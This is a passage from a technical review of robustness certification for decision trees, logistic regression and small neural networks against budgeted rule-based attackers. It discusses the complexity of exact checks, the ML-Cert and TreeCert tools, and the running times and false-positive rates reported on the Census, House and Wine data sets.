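| Instance | Correct label | Cheapest successful change | Smallest successful budget |
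|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | −1 | lower x1 to 5, one use | 5 |
| (9, 8) | −1 | raise x2 above 10, three uses | 12 |
| (9, 7) | −1 | raise x2 above 10, four uses | 16 |
| (5, 11) | +1 | none | no budget suffices |

At a budget of 10, the check certifies (9, 8), which an analysis with fractional counters would flag. It also handles the tree from the earlier example, which returns +1 only when x1 is at most 5.5 and x2 is above 9.4. From (6, 8), meeting the first condition uses 5 units of budget and meeting the second uses 8, so reaching the +1 leaf would take 13, which exceeds the budget.

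One pass over the test set also gives the loss under attack for every budget. On these four instances, the loss is 0 for budgets below 5, 0.25 from 5, 0.5 from 12 and 0.75 from 16. Calzavara and colleagues would like a tool to find the smallest budget that causes a given error rate. For a single tree, sorting the last column is enough to do this.

If only one rule applies to each feature and it moves the feature in one direction by any amount up to a fixed step, computing cost(f) takes a division, a rounding and a check of the precondition. The work per instance is then proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features. The budget appears only in the final comparison, so a budget of 6,000 takes no longer to check than a budget of 60.

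When several rules apply to the same feature, the checker has more work to do because the attacker may combine them. Suppose one rule raises income by up to 1,000 at a cost of 3 and another by up to 1,500 at a cost of 4. The checker can build a table of the values the attacker can reach for each whole amount spent. If every rule also permits a change of zero, these values form a single interval, so each row holds only two numbers. The table has one row per unit of budget, so the time grows in proportion to K.

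### The same check under a distance

Leaf-by-leaf checks already exist for distance-based attackers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, calculate how far each feature must move to enter a leaf's box. An L∞ attacker can move all features at once, so the ε needed to reach the leaf is the largest of these distances. The smallest ε over all leaves with a wrong label is exactly the size of the smallest successful attack. Computing every box takes time proportional to n·d for a tree with n nodes and d features. Measuring the distances on the way down the tree makes the time proportional to n instead.

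*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) describes the version for any Lp norm, the family of distances that includes L∞. Its procedure computes the boxes once and reuses them for all test instances, much as ML-Cert reuses its analysis of the attacker.

Under rules, the check adds up the costs for all features instead of taking the maximum. The nearest distance is L1, which adds up the changes to all features, but under rules the cost of a change rises in steps. In TREANT, Calzavara and colleagues approximate an L1 attacker with rules that move a feature by up to a small amount in either direction and cost that same amount. They note that expressing L∞ this way would require a separate budget for each feature instead of a single shared one. The check above would then compare each cost(f) with the budget for f, without a sum.

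### When one feature unlocks another

The argument for a single tree fails if a rule's precondition involves a feature other than the one the rule changes. Suppose an applicant can change "unmarried" to "married" at a cost of 3, and can add up to 10,000 to the household income at a cost of 4, but only if the form says "married". An unmarried applicant with an income of 30,000 who wants to reach a leaf that requires more than 35,000 must make both changes, at a total cost of 7. A checker that considers only income computes an infinite cost if it treats the income rule as unavailable, or a cost of 4 if it ignores marital status.

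Such an attacker can also make a single change that unlocks several others, so the total cost is no longer a sum of separate costs for each feature. This can make even a single tree hard to check. A leaf may require changes to many features, each of which becomes possible after any one of several unlocking changes. The attacker must then find the smallest set of unlocking changes that makes all the required changes possible. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can verify in polynomial time, and nobody has found such an algorithm.

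The rule-based attacker of Calzavara and colleagues lacks this power because each rule's precondition concerns only the feature that the rule changes. ML-Cert could still analyse an attacker with this power, though perhaps with more false positives. For a single tree and the standard rules, the exact check is simpler and more precise than enumeration or abstract interpretation.

### Logistic regression as a knapsack problem

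A logistic regression's prediction can change within a cell, so a list of representatives drawn from a tree's thresholds may miss attacks. But the attacker only has to move one number, the score w·x + k, past zero.

The check against an L∞ attacker takes one line of arithmetic. The worst attack moves every feature by the full ε in the harmful direction, which changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The instance is safe if this change is too small to flip the score's sign. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, point out that closed-form answers like this exist only for the simplest models, such as linear classifiers.

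A shared budget makes the problem harder. Each use of a rule has a cost and moves the score by some amount, and the attacker wants the largest total movement that the budget allows. This is the knapsack problem, with costs as weights, score movements as values and the budget as the capacity. The attacker must apply each use in full or not at all.

Consider a model that predicts +1 when −0.5·x1 + 0.44·x2 − 1.57 is zero or more. The instance (6, 8) has a score of −1.05, and its correct label is −1. One full use of r1 lowers x1 by 1 and raises the score by 0.5 at a cost of 5. One full use of r2 raises x2 by 1 and the score by 0.44 at a cost of 4. With a budget of 10, the attacker has three sensible options:

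- r1 twice, for a gain of 1.00;
- each rule once, for a gain of 0.94;
- r2 twice, for a gain of 0.88.

None of them reaches 1.05, so the instance is safe. An analysis with fractional counters also allows r2 to be used two and a half times. This is the best fractional choice, because r2 gains 0.11 per unit of budget and r1 only 0.10. It gains 1.10 in total, so the analysis would report a possible attack. The integer hull of the counters, which limits the total number of uses to two, would allow a gain of only 1.00 and would certify the instance.

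If preconditions do not interfere, the fractional gain exceeds the true one by less than the gain from a single use of the most efficient rule. This is because the best fractional attack spends the whole budget on that rule, and dropping the last, incomplete use leaves a real attack. Only instances whose scores lie in that narrow band can become false positives for this reason. The band disappears when the budget is a multiple of the rule's cost. This is always the case in the experiments of Calzavara and colleagues, so this type of error can arise there only if a precondition prevents the attacker from spending the whole budget on the most efficient rule.

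Solving the problem exactly takes little computation when costs are whole numbers. The checker fills in a table with the best gain for each budget from 0 to K. For each budget, it tries each rule as the last one used and adds the gain from that use to the table entry for the remaining budget. With four rules and a budget of 60, this takes at most 240 steps per instance.

Because of preconditions, a shorter step sometimes allows an extra one. From x2 = 8.5, two full uses of r2 lead to 10.5, where the rule no longer applies. Stopping at 10 after the second use allows a third, which reaches 11. The checker can account for this by first computing the best gain on each feature for each amount of budget used, then using a second table to divide the budget among the features.

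The size of the tables grows with K itself, which grows much faster than the number of digits needed to write it, so the algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial. In a close parallel, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) reduces the check of a restricted class of boosted ensembles to a knapsack problem and proves that the check is NP-hard in general. The proof builds an ensemble in which pushing feature i past its threshold uses s_i of the budget and also gains s_i. A budget of S can then gain S only if some of these numbers add up to exactly S, and deciding whether they do is the subset sum problem. The same construction works for logistic regression if preconditions let the attacker use each rule only once. This kind of hardness doesn't matter in practice for a lender with four rules and budgets in the tens.

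The two-table method works for any score that is a sum of terms with one feature each, even if the score is not linear. Boosted decision stumps have such a score because the model adds up the numerical outputs of trees that each make a single test. Against an L∞ attacker, Andriushchenko and Hein treat each feature separately, sort its thresholds, and find the exact worst case for T stumps in time proportional to T log T. With a shared budget, the features are no longer independent, and the checker has to divide the budget between them as it does for logistic regression.

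### Tree ensembles

In a full ensemble, each tree may test several features, and the trees interact. Calzavara and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with three trees that vote. An instance has x1 = 11, and the attacker can move x1 by up to 2 either way. The first tree changes its vote if x1 falls to 10, and the second if x1 rises above 12. The third has its threshold at 17, which the attacker can't reach. The attacker can make either the first or the second tree vote wrongly, but no single value of x1 does both, so at least two of the three always vote correctly. A checker that examined the trees one at a time would find two vulnerable trees and wrongly report that the attacker can change the majority vote.

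An exact checker must therefore look for a combination of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes all overlap within the attacker's reach. Chen and colleagues turn this into a graph problem. Each reachable leaf becomes a point, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a common region. A set of T mutually connected leaves in an ensemble of T trees therefore corresponds to a real input, and the checker only has to add up the votes of each such set.

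With T trees of at most n leaves each, there can be n^T of these sets. Chen and colleagues derive a second bound, (2Tn)^d for d features, and the actual running time is on the order of the smaller bound. The check therefore takes polynomial time when the number of features is fixed. A rule-based attacker leaves most features unchanged, so d needs to count only the features the attacker can change. Even with four such features, the second bound is still about 1.7 × 10^15 for 100 trees with 32 leaves each.

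With no limit on trees or features, the problem is NP-complete, a result that Chen and colleagues credit to Kantchelian and colleagues. A reduction from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, shows why. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each variable becomes a binary feature that the attacker can set freely, and each clause becomes a small tree that votes +1 if the clause holds and −1 otherwise. For c clauses, the ensemble also includes c − 1 trees that always vote −1. The majority is then +1 only if every clause tree votes +1, so a successful attack is a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

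Rewriting rules can also describe this attacker, with a cost of 1 per flip and a budget equal to the number of letters, so the hardness does not depend on using distances. The hardness result concerns arbitrary ensembles, and a training algorithm can avoid it by producing ensembles from a restricted class that a checker can handle in polynomial time.

### Networks with one hidden layer

According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), checking whether a neural network without ReLU, in which each neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged, can reach a given set of outputs reduces to linear programming. Linear programming means optimising a linear expression under linear inequalities, and it can be done in polynomial time. ReLUs make the problem hard because each one can be either on or off.

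Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that the question is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even with a single hidden layer and one output. Katz and colleagues had published the result earlier, but their proof had gaps. They argued that the problem belongs to NP because one can guess a suitable input and run the network on it, but they didn't prove that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are on. The network is linear for any fixed pattern of neurons, so a linear program can find a suitable input or prove that none exists for that pattern.

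This proof also yields an exact algorithm that goes through all the patterns, at most 2^m for m neurons, and solves one linear program for each. The check takes polynomial time if the number of neurons has a fixed limit. The two had already concluded in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that the number of ReLU neurons makes the problem hard.

The networks that Calzavara and colleagues train for ML-Cert have 4, 8 or 12 hidden neurons, so they have at most 4,096 patterns of neurons switched on and off. Most of those patterns cannot occur if the attacker can change only a few features. Each neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary. If the attacker can change four features, 12 such boundaries divide the space of possible changes into at most 794 regions, each with one pattern.

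For the four Census rules and a budget of 60, 140 of the 588 combinations use the whole budget, and these cover every change the others allow. If each rule permits any change up to its full step, every combination lets the attacker move within a box. An exact check would then need at most 140 × 794, or about 111,000, linear programs per instance, each with four unknowns. This is a lot of computation for one loan applicant, but it is finite and produces no false positives. A better algorithm would avoid solving most of these linear programs.

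Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, strengthen the hardness result. They prove that verifying a network with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard, and finding a violation is therefore NP-hard, for any input region that contains a small ball. Reducing the attacker's budget shrinks the region but does not remove this hardness.

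The proof by Froese and colleagues starts from a graph whose edges carry positive and negative weights. For each edge between points i and j, the network computes |xi − xj| with two ReLU neurons and multiplies it by the edge's weight. If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the total weight of the edges between points with input 0 and points with input 1. In a triangle with weights 3, −2 and −2, separating one end of the edge of weight 3 from the other two points gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the network can output a positive number. Deciding whether a graph can be divided in two with a positive total is NP-complete, and they show that the network can output a positive number only if such a division exists.

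This network has no constants, so halving every input halves the output. If a positive output exists anywhere, one also exists as close to the origin as we like. Adding suitable constants moves the origin to any chosen instance. In the worst case, an exact check against an L∞ attacker is therefore as hard for a tiny ε as for a large one.

The result does not hold for every rule-based attacker. If the budget covers only one use of one rule, the attacker can change only one feature at a time, so the attack set contains no ball. The checker then only has to find where each neuron switches along a few line segments, which is easy. A small budget can therefore make exact verification easier when it limits how many features change at once, but a small ε does not impose that limit.

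Unless P = NP, NP-hardness rules out an algorithm that is fast in every case. It does not imply that the running time must be exponential, and an algorithm could still be fast on many of the networks that people train.

### The worst case for polyhedra

Abstract interpretation avoids these hardness results by allowing false positives, but its own steps can be slow. Miné's exponential worst-case figure for polyhedra comes from the relation between their inequalities and corners. Polka keeps a list of each, because adding a test is easy with inequalities and merging two branches is easy with corners. Converting one list into the other can produce an exponentially longer list. For example, a box in n dimensions needs only 2n inequalities but has 2^n corners. In general, k inequalities in n variables can produce on the order of k^⌊n/2⌋ corners, where ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down.

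An L∞ attacker who can change all 51 features of Census would give Polka a box with 2^51 corners, although intervals describe the same set with 102 numbers. The rule-based attacker produces a polyhedron with far fewer corners. If each of four rules moves its own feature in one direction, and we ignore preconditions, there are eight unknowns once ModelAnalyzer has filled in an instance: four counters and four changed values. Four inequalities state that no feature moves backwards, four limit each movement by the matching counter, and one limits the total cost. The polyhedron has nine corners. At one of them, the attacker spends nothing. At each of the others, the attacker spends the entire budget on one rule and either moves its feature as far as possible or leaves it unchanged.

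Raising the budget from 10 to 60 increases the number of combinations from 8 to 588, but the number of corners stays at nine and only the constant in the cost inequality changes. This is the best theoretical reason to expect ML-Cert to cope with large budgets better than enumeration. The budget still affects the number of rounds in the attacker's loop, but the tool does that work only once.

The classifier also adds to the running time. Each test in a tree cuts the polyhedron with another inequality, and a tree with n leaves can require up to n separate regions. In a network, every hidden neuron adds a variable and a merge of two branches. Twelve hidden neurons raise the number of variables from eight to twenty, and the worst-case number of corners grows exponentially with the number of variables. This bound doesn't predict how large the polyhedra become in practice, but it gives a reason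 to expect networks to be the slowest of the three models to certify.

Trace partitioning multiplies the work again. The two rules of the example attacker gave four states, and q rules on different features can give 2^q. That is 16 states for the four rules of Census, 1,024 for ten rules and 1,048,576 for twenty. Filling in an instance removes most of them, but the analysis of the attacker has to create them first. A lender covering twenty different lies could therefore face as many states as there are ways to flip twenty binary features.

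## Timed experiments: certification against enumeration as the budget grows

Judging by their complexity, enumeration should slow down quickly as the budget grows, and ML-Cert much less. Calzavara and colleagues timed both methods on the same decision trees, with budgets from 10 to 60. They also timed ML-Cert on logistic regression and neural networks, where they had no sound method to compare it with.

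### Data sets, attackers and models

The experiments use three public data sets:

| Data set | Instances | Features | Share of the larger class | What the classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 29,169 | 51 | 0.75 | whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year |
| House | 21,613 | 19 | 0.51 | whether a house costs at least the median price |
| Wine | 6,497 | 12 | 0.63 | whether a wine scores at least 6 for quality |

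Calzavara and colleagues kept a tenth of Census and House for testing, and a fifth of Wine because it is smaller. That gives about 2,917, 2,161 and 1,300 test instances. Each data set has its own attacker with four rules. On Census, the attacker can:

- raise the capital gain by 200 at a cost of 5, if it lies in [0, 100000];
- lower the capital loss by 200 at a cost of 5, if it lies in [0, 100000];
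- raise the number of work hours by 1 at a cost of 10, if it lies in [0, 40];
- raise the age by 1 at a cost of 10, if it lies in [0, 40].

With a budget of 60, this attacker can add 2,400 to the capital gain, add 6 years to the age, or divide the budget among several features. The preconditions stop some changes early. For example, someone who works 40 hours can claim 41 but no more, because 41 is outside the range of values that the precondition allows the attacker to change.

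On House, every rule uses 5 units of the attacker's budget. Three rules each add 50 square feet, one to the living space, one to the land, and one to the average living space of the 15 closest houses. The fourth makes the building 10 years newer. On Wine, lowering the residual sugar by 0.01 uses 2 units. Raising the alcohol level by 0.01, lowering the volatile acidity by 0.01, and lowering the free sulfur dioxide by 0.1 use 5 units each.

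The budgets run from 10 to 60 in steps of 10, except on House, where they stop at 40. Enumeration supplies the correct answers for judging ML-Cert, and it became intractable on House at larger budgets. Calzavara and colleagues set the preconditions and step sizes after looking at how the data were distributed. They designed the attackers mainly to test the tool, and note that a real application would need experts to define the threats.

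They trained the models with scikit-learn, a standard Python library, and chose their settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the training data and measures its error on the rest, using different parts each time. The candidate trees had 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 leaves, and the candidate networks had 4, 8 or 12 hidden neurons. For logistic regression, they tried seven strengths of regularisation, which penalises large weights. For the main experiments, they kept only the model of each type with the best ordinary accuracy on each data set, without considering resistance to attack or ease of analysis. They do not report which sizes they chose, so the network for Census may have more neurons than the network for Wine, which would account for some of the difference in running time.

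A budget of 60 is also hard to interpret without the costs of the rules, because the number of rule uses it allows is a better guide to the difficulty of enumeration than the budget itself. In earlier work on TREANT, Calzavara and colleagues enumerated attacks on ensembles of up to 100 trees with budgets of up to 120, and found this computationally demanding but "scalable enough" for their experiments. Their Wine rules cost between 20 and 50 units, so a budget of 120 allowed at most six uses. Under the ML-Cert rules, a budget of 60 allows up to thirty.

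### ML-Cert and enumeration on decision trees

On Census with a budget of 60, Calzavara and colleagues needed 2.4 hours to enumerate the representative attacks and 46 minutes to run ML-Cert. On House with a budget of 40, enumeration took almost 4 hours and ML-Cert about 6 minutes. ML-Cert was about three times as fast on Census and almost forty times as fast on House.

They attribute the long enumeration time on House to the tree, which uses many different thresholds. Counting combinations of rules supports this. Ignoring preconditions, the House attacker has 495 ways to spend a budget of 40, slightly fewer than the 588 ways the Census attacker has to spend 60. Yet enumeration took about twice as long per instance on House, so most of the extra time must come from cutting each rule's range at the thresholds.

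Both comparisons use the largest budget for their data set. At smaller budgets on Census, enumeration is faster. Calzavara and colleagues report that each increase of 10 in the budget multiplied the enumeration time by two to three, so we estimate the times at smaller budgets by working backwards from 2.4 hours at a budget of 60. For ML-Cert, we multiply the average time per instance by the size of the test set. The table shows both estimates in minutes.

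| Budget (Census, decision tree) | ML-Cert | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 0.6 to 4.5 |
| 20 | 54 | 2 to 9 |
| 30 | 67 | 5 to 18 |
| 40 | 60 | 16 to 36 |
| 50 | 65 | 48 to 72 |
| 60 | 46 | 144 |

Enumeration is clearly faster up to a budget of 40, and at 10 it is at least seven times as fast. At 50 the running times are too close to tell which method is faster, and ML-Cert is clearly faster only at 60. Enumeration also produces no false positives for trees, so a lender facing an attacker with a budget of 30 would have no reason to use ML-Cert on this tree.

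The lender may also want the loss under attack at each of the six budgets from 10 to 60. ML-Cert has to run once per budget, which takes about 5.4 hours in total. An enumeration with a budget of 60 generates all the attacks that smaller budgets allow. If the program recorded the smallest budget that allows each attack, a single run of 2.4 hours would give all six results.

On House, enumeration probably isn't faster than ML-Cert even at a budget of 10, where ML-Cert takes only 3.6 minutes. For enumeration to be faster there, its running time would have to more than quadruple with each of the three later budget increases, and Calzavara and colleagues describe it as remarkably slow on House even for small budgets. On Wine, ML-Cert takes about 3 minutes at a budget of 10 and 6.5 minutes at 60. Enumeration probably took about 20 minutes at 60, since the time axis of their plot ends near that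 value. If its running time grew at the same rate as on Census, enumeration would be faster than ML-Cert up to a budget of 30 and about as fast at 40.

For a single tree, the leaf-by-leaf check from the previous section is exact and its running time hardly depends on the budget, so it would probably be faster than both ML-Cert and enumeration, though nobody has timed it on these trees. The experiments therefore show only that ML-Cert can be faster than enumeration, not that it can be faster than exact methods in general.

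### The experiments with TreeCert

Calzavara and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2020 with TreeCert, using the same data sets and rules. The budgets for Census were 20, 40, 60 and 80. TreeCert always finished in less than an hour. Enumeration on Census took three times as long with each increase in the budget, and needed more than 12 hours at a budget of 100.

ML-Cert's slowest tree run took 67 minutes, slightly over the limit for TreeCert's runs. But the two tools analysed different trees. We know this because enumeration gives a tree's exact loss under attack, and on House with a budget of 40 this was 0.18 in 2020 and 0.16 later. So we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference in time comes from the tool.

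Both papers describe their method as scaling to cases intractable for enumeration. The timings support this only indirectly, because enumeration finished at every budget for which the papers report the tool's running time. Calzavara and colleagues give no TreeCert time for Census at a budget of 100, and the later experiments on House stop at a budget of 40 for ML-Cert as well. ML-Cert's times on House rise so slowly that a budget of 60 would probably take only a few minutes more, but this is an extrapolation.

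### Is the measured growth exponential?

Both papers describe an exponential trend in enumeration time. Exponential growth multiplies the running time by the same factor for each equal increase in the budget, while under polynomial growth that factor shrinks as the budget gets larger. But the number of ways to spend a budget on the four Census rules is a polynomial, and up to a budget of 60 it grows by an average factor of 2.4 for each increase of 10, well within the measured range of two to three.

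Comparing the two papers gives a rough test of the growth rate. If the time doubled or tripled with every 10 units of budget, it would grow by a factor of four to nine with every 20. In 2020, Calzavara and colleagues measured a factor of three for every 20. Over the same budgets, the number of combinations grows by an average factor of 3.7 per step, from 30 at a budget of 20 to 1,485 at 80. This polynomial growth is thus closer to both measurements, although the papers used different trees and published rounded factors.

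The run of more than 12 hours is consistent with enumeration time growing either in proportion to the number of combinations or by a constant factor per step. If enumeration takes 2.4 hours at a budget of 60, it would take about 13 hours at 100 with proportional growth and about 75 hours with a constant factor of 2.4 per step.

Pushak, Mu and Hoos, in *Empirical Scaling Analyzer*, describe a more careful way to study how running time grows. Their program fits several candidate curves to running times on smaller problems, then checks each curve's predictions against larger problems left out of the fit. It repeats the procedure on resampled data to estimate how uncertain the predictions are. They note that this test can reject a curve but can't prove that one is correct.

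Pushak and colleagues also tested the program on artificial running times whose true curve they knew. With few problem sizes, it sometimes accepted a curve that grew faster than the true polynomial but slower than an ordinary exponential. It never classified polynomial data as an ordinary exponential solely because there were few sizes, but its predictions covered problems more than twice as large as any used in the fit. They recommend at least 11 sizes for robust results. The ML-Cert experiments have six budgets on Census and Wine and four on House, with no larger budgets set aside to test a prediction.

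A run at a budget of 120 on 100 randomly chosen Census instances would be more informative. It should take about 50 minutes if the time is proportional to the number of combinations, or about 14 hours if the time grows by a factor of 2.4 per step.

For a user with a fixed set of rules, the difference matters most at large budgets. Enumeration is slower than ML-Cert on Census at a budget of 60 under either curve, but if the growth is polynomial, a faster computer or a better program can extend the range of usable budgets much further.

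### Seconds per instance for the three models

The next table gives the average time that Calzavara and colleagues report for ML-Cert to analyse one test instance, in seconds.

| Data set and model | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, decision tree | 0.66 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Census, logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
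| Census, neural network | 3.90 | 5.00 | 4.37 | 4.80 | 6.05 | 8.63 |
| House, decision tree | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | – | – |
| House, logistic regression | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | – | – |
| House, neural network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Wine, decision tree | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Wine, logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Wine, neural network | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

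Networks are the slowest model on every data set, as we expected from the theory, and logistic regression is the fastest. At a budget of 60, the whole Census test set takes about 7 hours for the network, 46 minutes for the tree and 19 minutes for logistic regression. On House and Wine, even the networks finish within 35 minutes.

Calzavara and colleagues write that the average time is consistently below one second for everything except the Census network. But in their figures, the Census tree also takes more than a second at budgets of 20, 30, 40 and 50. The error is small, but it affects the case they use for their main comparison.

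Raising the budget slows ML-Cert much less than it slows enumeration. As the budget grows from 10 to 60, ML-Cert's time per instance grows by a factor of 1.4 for the Census tree and 2.2 for the Census network. The largest increase in the table is for logistic regression on Wine, by a factor of about 4, which is less than the sixfold increase in the budget.

On House and Wine, the times rise or stay level as the budget grows. One likely reason is that a stronger attacker makes more of the classifier's branches reachable. A test that always sends an instance left at a budget of 10 may send it either way at 60, and the analysis must then follow both branches. This can't fully explain the pattern, because logistic regression has only one test. The averages may also include a share of the time spent analyzing the attacker's loop, which is done once and can take more rounds when the budget is larger.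 The totals that Calzavara and colleagues report equal the averages multiplied by the number of test instances, so either the averages include this work or it takes too little time to notice.

On Census, a larger budget sometimes makes the analysis faster. The tree is slowest at a budget of 30 and logistic regression at 40, and the network takes less time at 30 than at 20. Calzavara and colleagues do not explain this. Widening is probably not the cause, although it would reduce the computation by discarding the budget inequality. Without that inequality, the attacker could appear to raise the capital gain all the way to 100,000, and the tool would presumably report many false positives. It reported none for the tree at a budget of 50 and almost none at 60.

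Certification time rises and then falls for both the tree and logistic regression as the budget grows. Both models face the same attacker, so the cause could be a change in the inequalities that describe the attacker or in the order in which Polka processes them. It could also be ordinary variation between runs, since the published averages come without any measure of spread.

Census is also the slowest data set for every model. The attacker changes only four of its 51 features, but Polka has to handle over a hundred variables if the tool's polyhedra include both variables for every feature. This may explain why logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, takes three to seven times as long on Census as on Wine.

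### False positives

Calzavara and colleagues measure ML-Cert's false positives in two ways. The false positive rate is the share of safe instances that the tool flags. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged instances that are safe. In symbols, with FP for false positives, TP for correctly flagged instances and TN for correctly certified ones:

- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- false discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP)

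They report 9 false positives for decision trees across all 16 combinations of data set and budget. The correct number must be at least 10, because they mark the false positive rate in 10 of the 16 runs as above zero but rounding to it. The certified loss still matches the true loss under attack to two decimal places in every run. On Wine with a budget of 60, the tree's error rate rises from 0.23 without an attacker to 0.38 with one, and ML-Cert reports 0.38. A classifier that called every wine good would have an error rate of 0.37 with or without an attacker.

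False positives can also disappear as the budget grows. The Census tree has some at budgets of 40 and 60 but none at 50. This can happen because an instance that the tool wrongly flags at one budget may be open to a real attack at the next. In the earlier example, an attack on the instance (9, 8) can succeed once the budget reaches 12.

The 2020 results were less precise. Calzavara and colleagues measured false positive rates of up to 0.03 and false discovery rates of up to 0.08 for TreeCert. Census had at most 5 false positives at any budget, but House had roughly 33 at a budget of 40, as calculated from its false discovery rate of 0.08. Trace partitioning is the main change to the analysis since then and probably explains most of the improvement, although the trees changed too.

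For logistic regression, Calzavara and colleagues found one false positive in 16 runs. For the neural networks, they found one on House and Wine combined. On Census, the network's false positive rate reached 0.02 at a budget of 60, and its false discovery rate reached 0.05. At that budget, the certified loss was 0.25, and the attacks they tried produced a loss of 0.24.

For logistic regression and neural networks, Calzavara and colleagues reused the representative attacks they had computed from the decision trees' thresholds. This set can omit attacks that succeed against other models. If ML-Cert flags an instance and none of the listed attacks succeeds, they count a false positive, even though a real attack may exist. The published false-positive counts for these two models are therefore upper bounds, and the measured loss under attack is a lower bound.

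For logistic regression this hardly matters, because the lower limit and ML-Cert's upper limit agree to two decimal places in every run. The tree attacks work so well because the most harmful change to a linear score is normally a full step in one direction. The enumeration always tries full steps, so the list usually contains the best attack. On Wine with a budget of 60, ML-Cert proves that the loss for logistic regression is at most 0.33, which is lower than the tree's 0.38, although the tree is more accurate without an attacker. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that the simpler model has more regular decision boundaries, which are harder to evade.

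A network's most harmful input may lie partway through a step, at a point where a neuron switches on or off, and the tree attacks can miss it. Some of the false positives on the Census network may therefore be real attacks, and we would need to check those instances exactly to know how many.

Calzavara and colleagues compare their false positive rates with a rate of 0.10, which they call a state-of-the-art reference for program analysis. The figure comes from *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018). Checks that run during code review at Google must produce less than 10% "effective false positives", meaning warnings after which the developer takes no positive action. This is a share of the warnings, so it is closer to the false discovery rate than to the false positive rate. The highest false discovery rates, 0.05 for ML-Cert and 0.08 for TreeCert,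 are still below 10%.

The false discovery rate counts a warning as correct even when the model gets the instance wrong without any attacker. For the Census network at a budget of 60, ML-Cert flags about 730 of the 2,917 test instances, and about 36 of these are false positives. The network mislabels roughly 440 of the 730 without an attacker. Among the other 290, where the verdict depends on the attacker, about one warning in eight is false. Calzavara and colleagues argue that individual false positives matter less here than in ordinary program analysis because the user mainly wants the total loss, and an error of 0.01 in that total is small.

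The tool's precision at budgets too large for enumeration is also uncertain. Calzavara and colleagues conclude from the 2020 results that the budget has little effect on precision and that TreeCert probably works as well at those budgets. The results for their Census tree support this, but on House the false discovery rate rose from 0.02 at a budget of 10 to 0.04, 0.06 and then 0.08 at 40. Trace partitioning seems to have removed that trend for trees, though the later Census network shows a similar one, with a rate of 0.01 at budgets of 20 to 40, 0.02 at 50 and 0.05 at 60. At a budget of 100, the certified loss would still be a valid upper limit, but it could be well above the true loss.

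## Experiments that vary the analysis, the attacker type and the model size

The main experiments don't show why some runs take much longer than others, because the networks may have had different numbers of neurons on different data sets and every run used rewriting rules, Polka and trace partitioning. Calzavara and colleagues therefore ran three smaller experiments: one without trace partitioning, one with Box instead of Polka for an L∞ attacker, and one with varying numbers of leaves and neurons. The first two use the same models on every data set, namely a tree with 256 leaves, a logistic regression, and a network with 8 hidden neurons.

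### Trace partitioning on and off

Partitioning separates instances that meet a rule's precondition from those that don't. The analysis is sound with or without it, so any instance that ML-Cert flags only when partitioning is off must be a false positive. The table gives the average time per instance and the number of flagged instances at the highest budget for each data set.

| Data set, budget and model | Seconds, off | Seconds, on | Flagged, off | Flagged, on |
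|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 60, decision tree | 0.29 | 0.73 | 636 | 636 |
| Census, 60, logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.29 | 852 | 684 |
| Census, 60, neural network | 8.55 | 8.27 | 722 | 644 |
| House, 40, decision tree | 0.39 | 0.26 | 419 | 364 |
| House, 40, logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.13 | 846 | 374 |
| House, 40, neural network | 9.50 | 0.85 | 736 | 257 |
| Wine, 60, decision tree | 0.20 | 0.26 | 523 | 500 |
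| Wine, 60, logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.15 | 443 | 429 |
| Wine, 60, neural network | 0.71 | 0.57 | 414 | 399 |

Partitioning helps the House network most, cutting the time for the whole test set from 5.7 hours to 31 minutes and the certified loss from 0.34 to 0.12. With partitioning, the analysis of the Census tree takes two and a half times as long and flags the same number of instances.

The preconditions probably explain why partitioning helps so much more on House than on Census. An attacker can enlarge a plot of land only if it measures at most 2,000 square feet, and can change the construction year only if it lies between 1900 and 1970. Without partitioning, the analysis loses these limits and lets the attacker enlarge any plot. The Census limits on capital gain and loss run from 0 to 100,000, so they rule out few changes. The limits of 40 on age and working hours matter more, but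 only once the attacker's budget allows several steps. At a budget of 10, partitioning removes no false positives on Census for any of the three models.

At 60, it removes 168 for the Census logistic regression and none for the tree. Without partitioning, the analysis lets a 50-year-old add six years. Each added year changes a logistic regression's score, but it affects a tree only if the age crosses a threshold.

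### Why more states can mean less work

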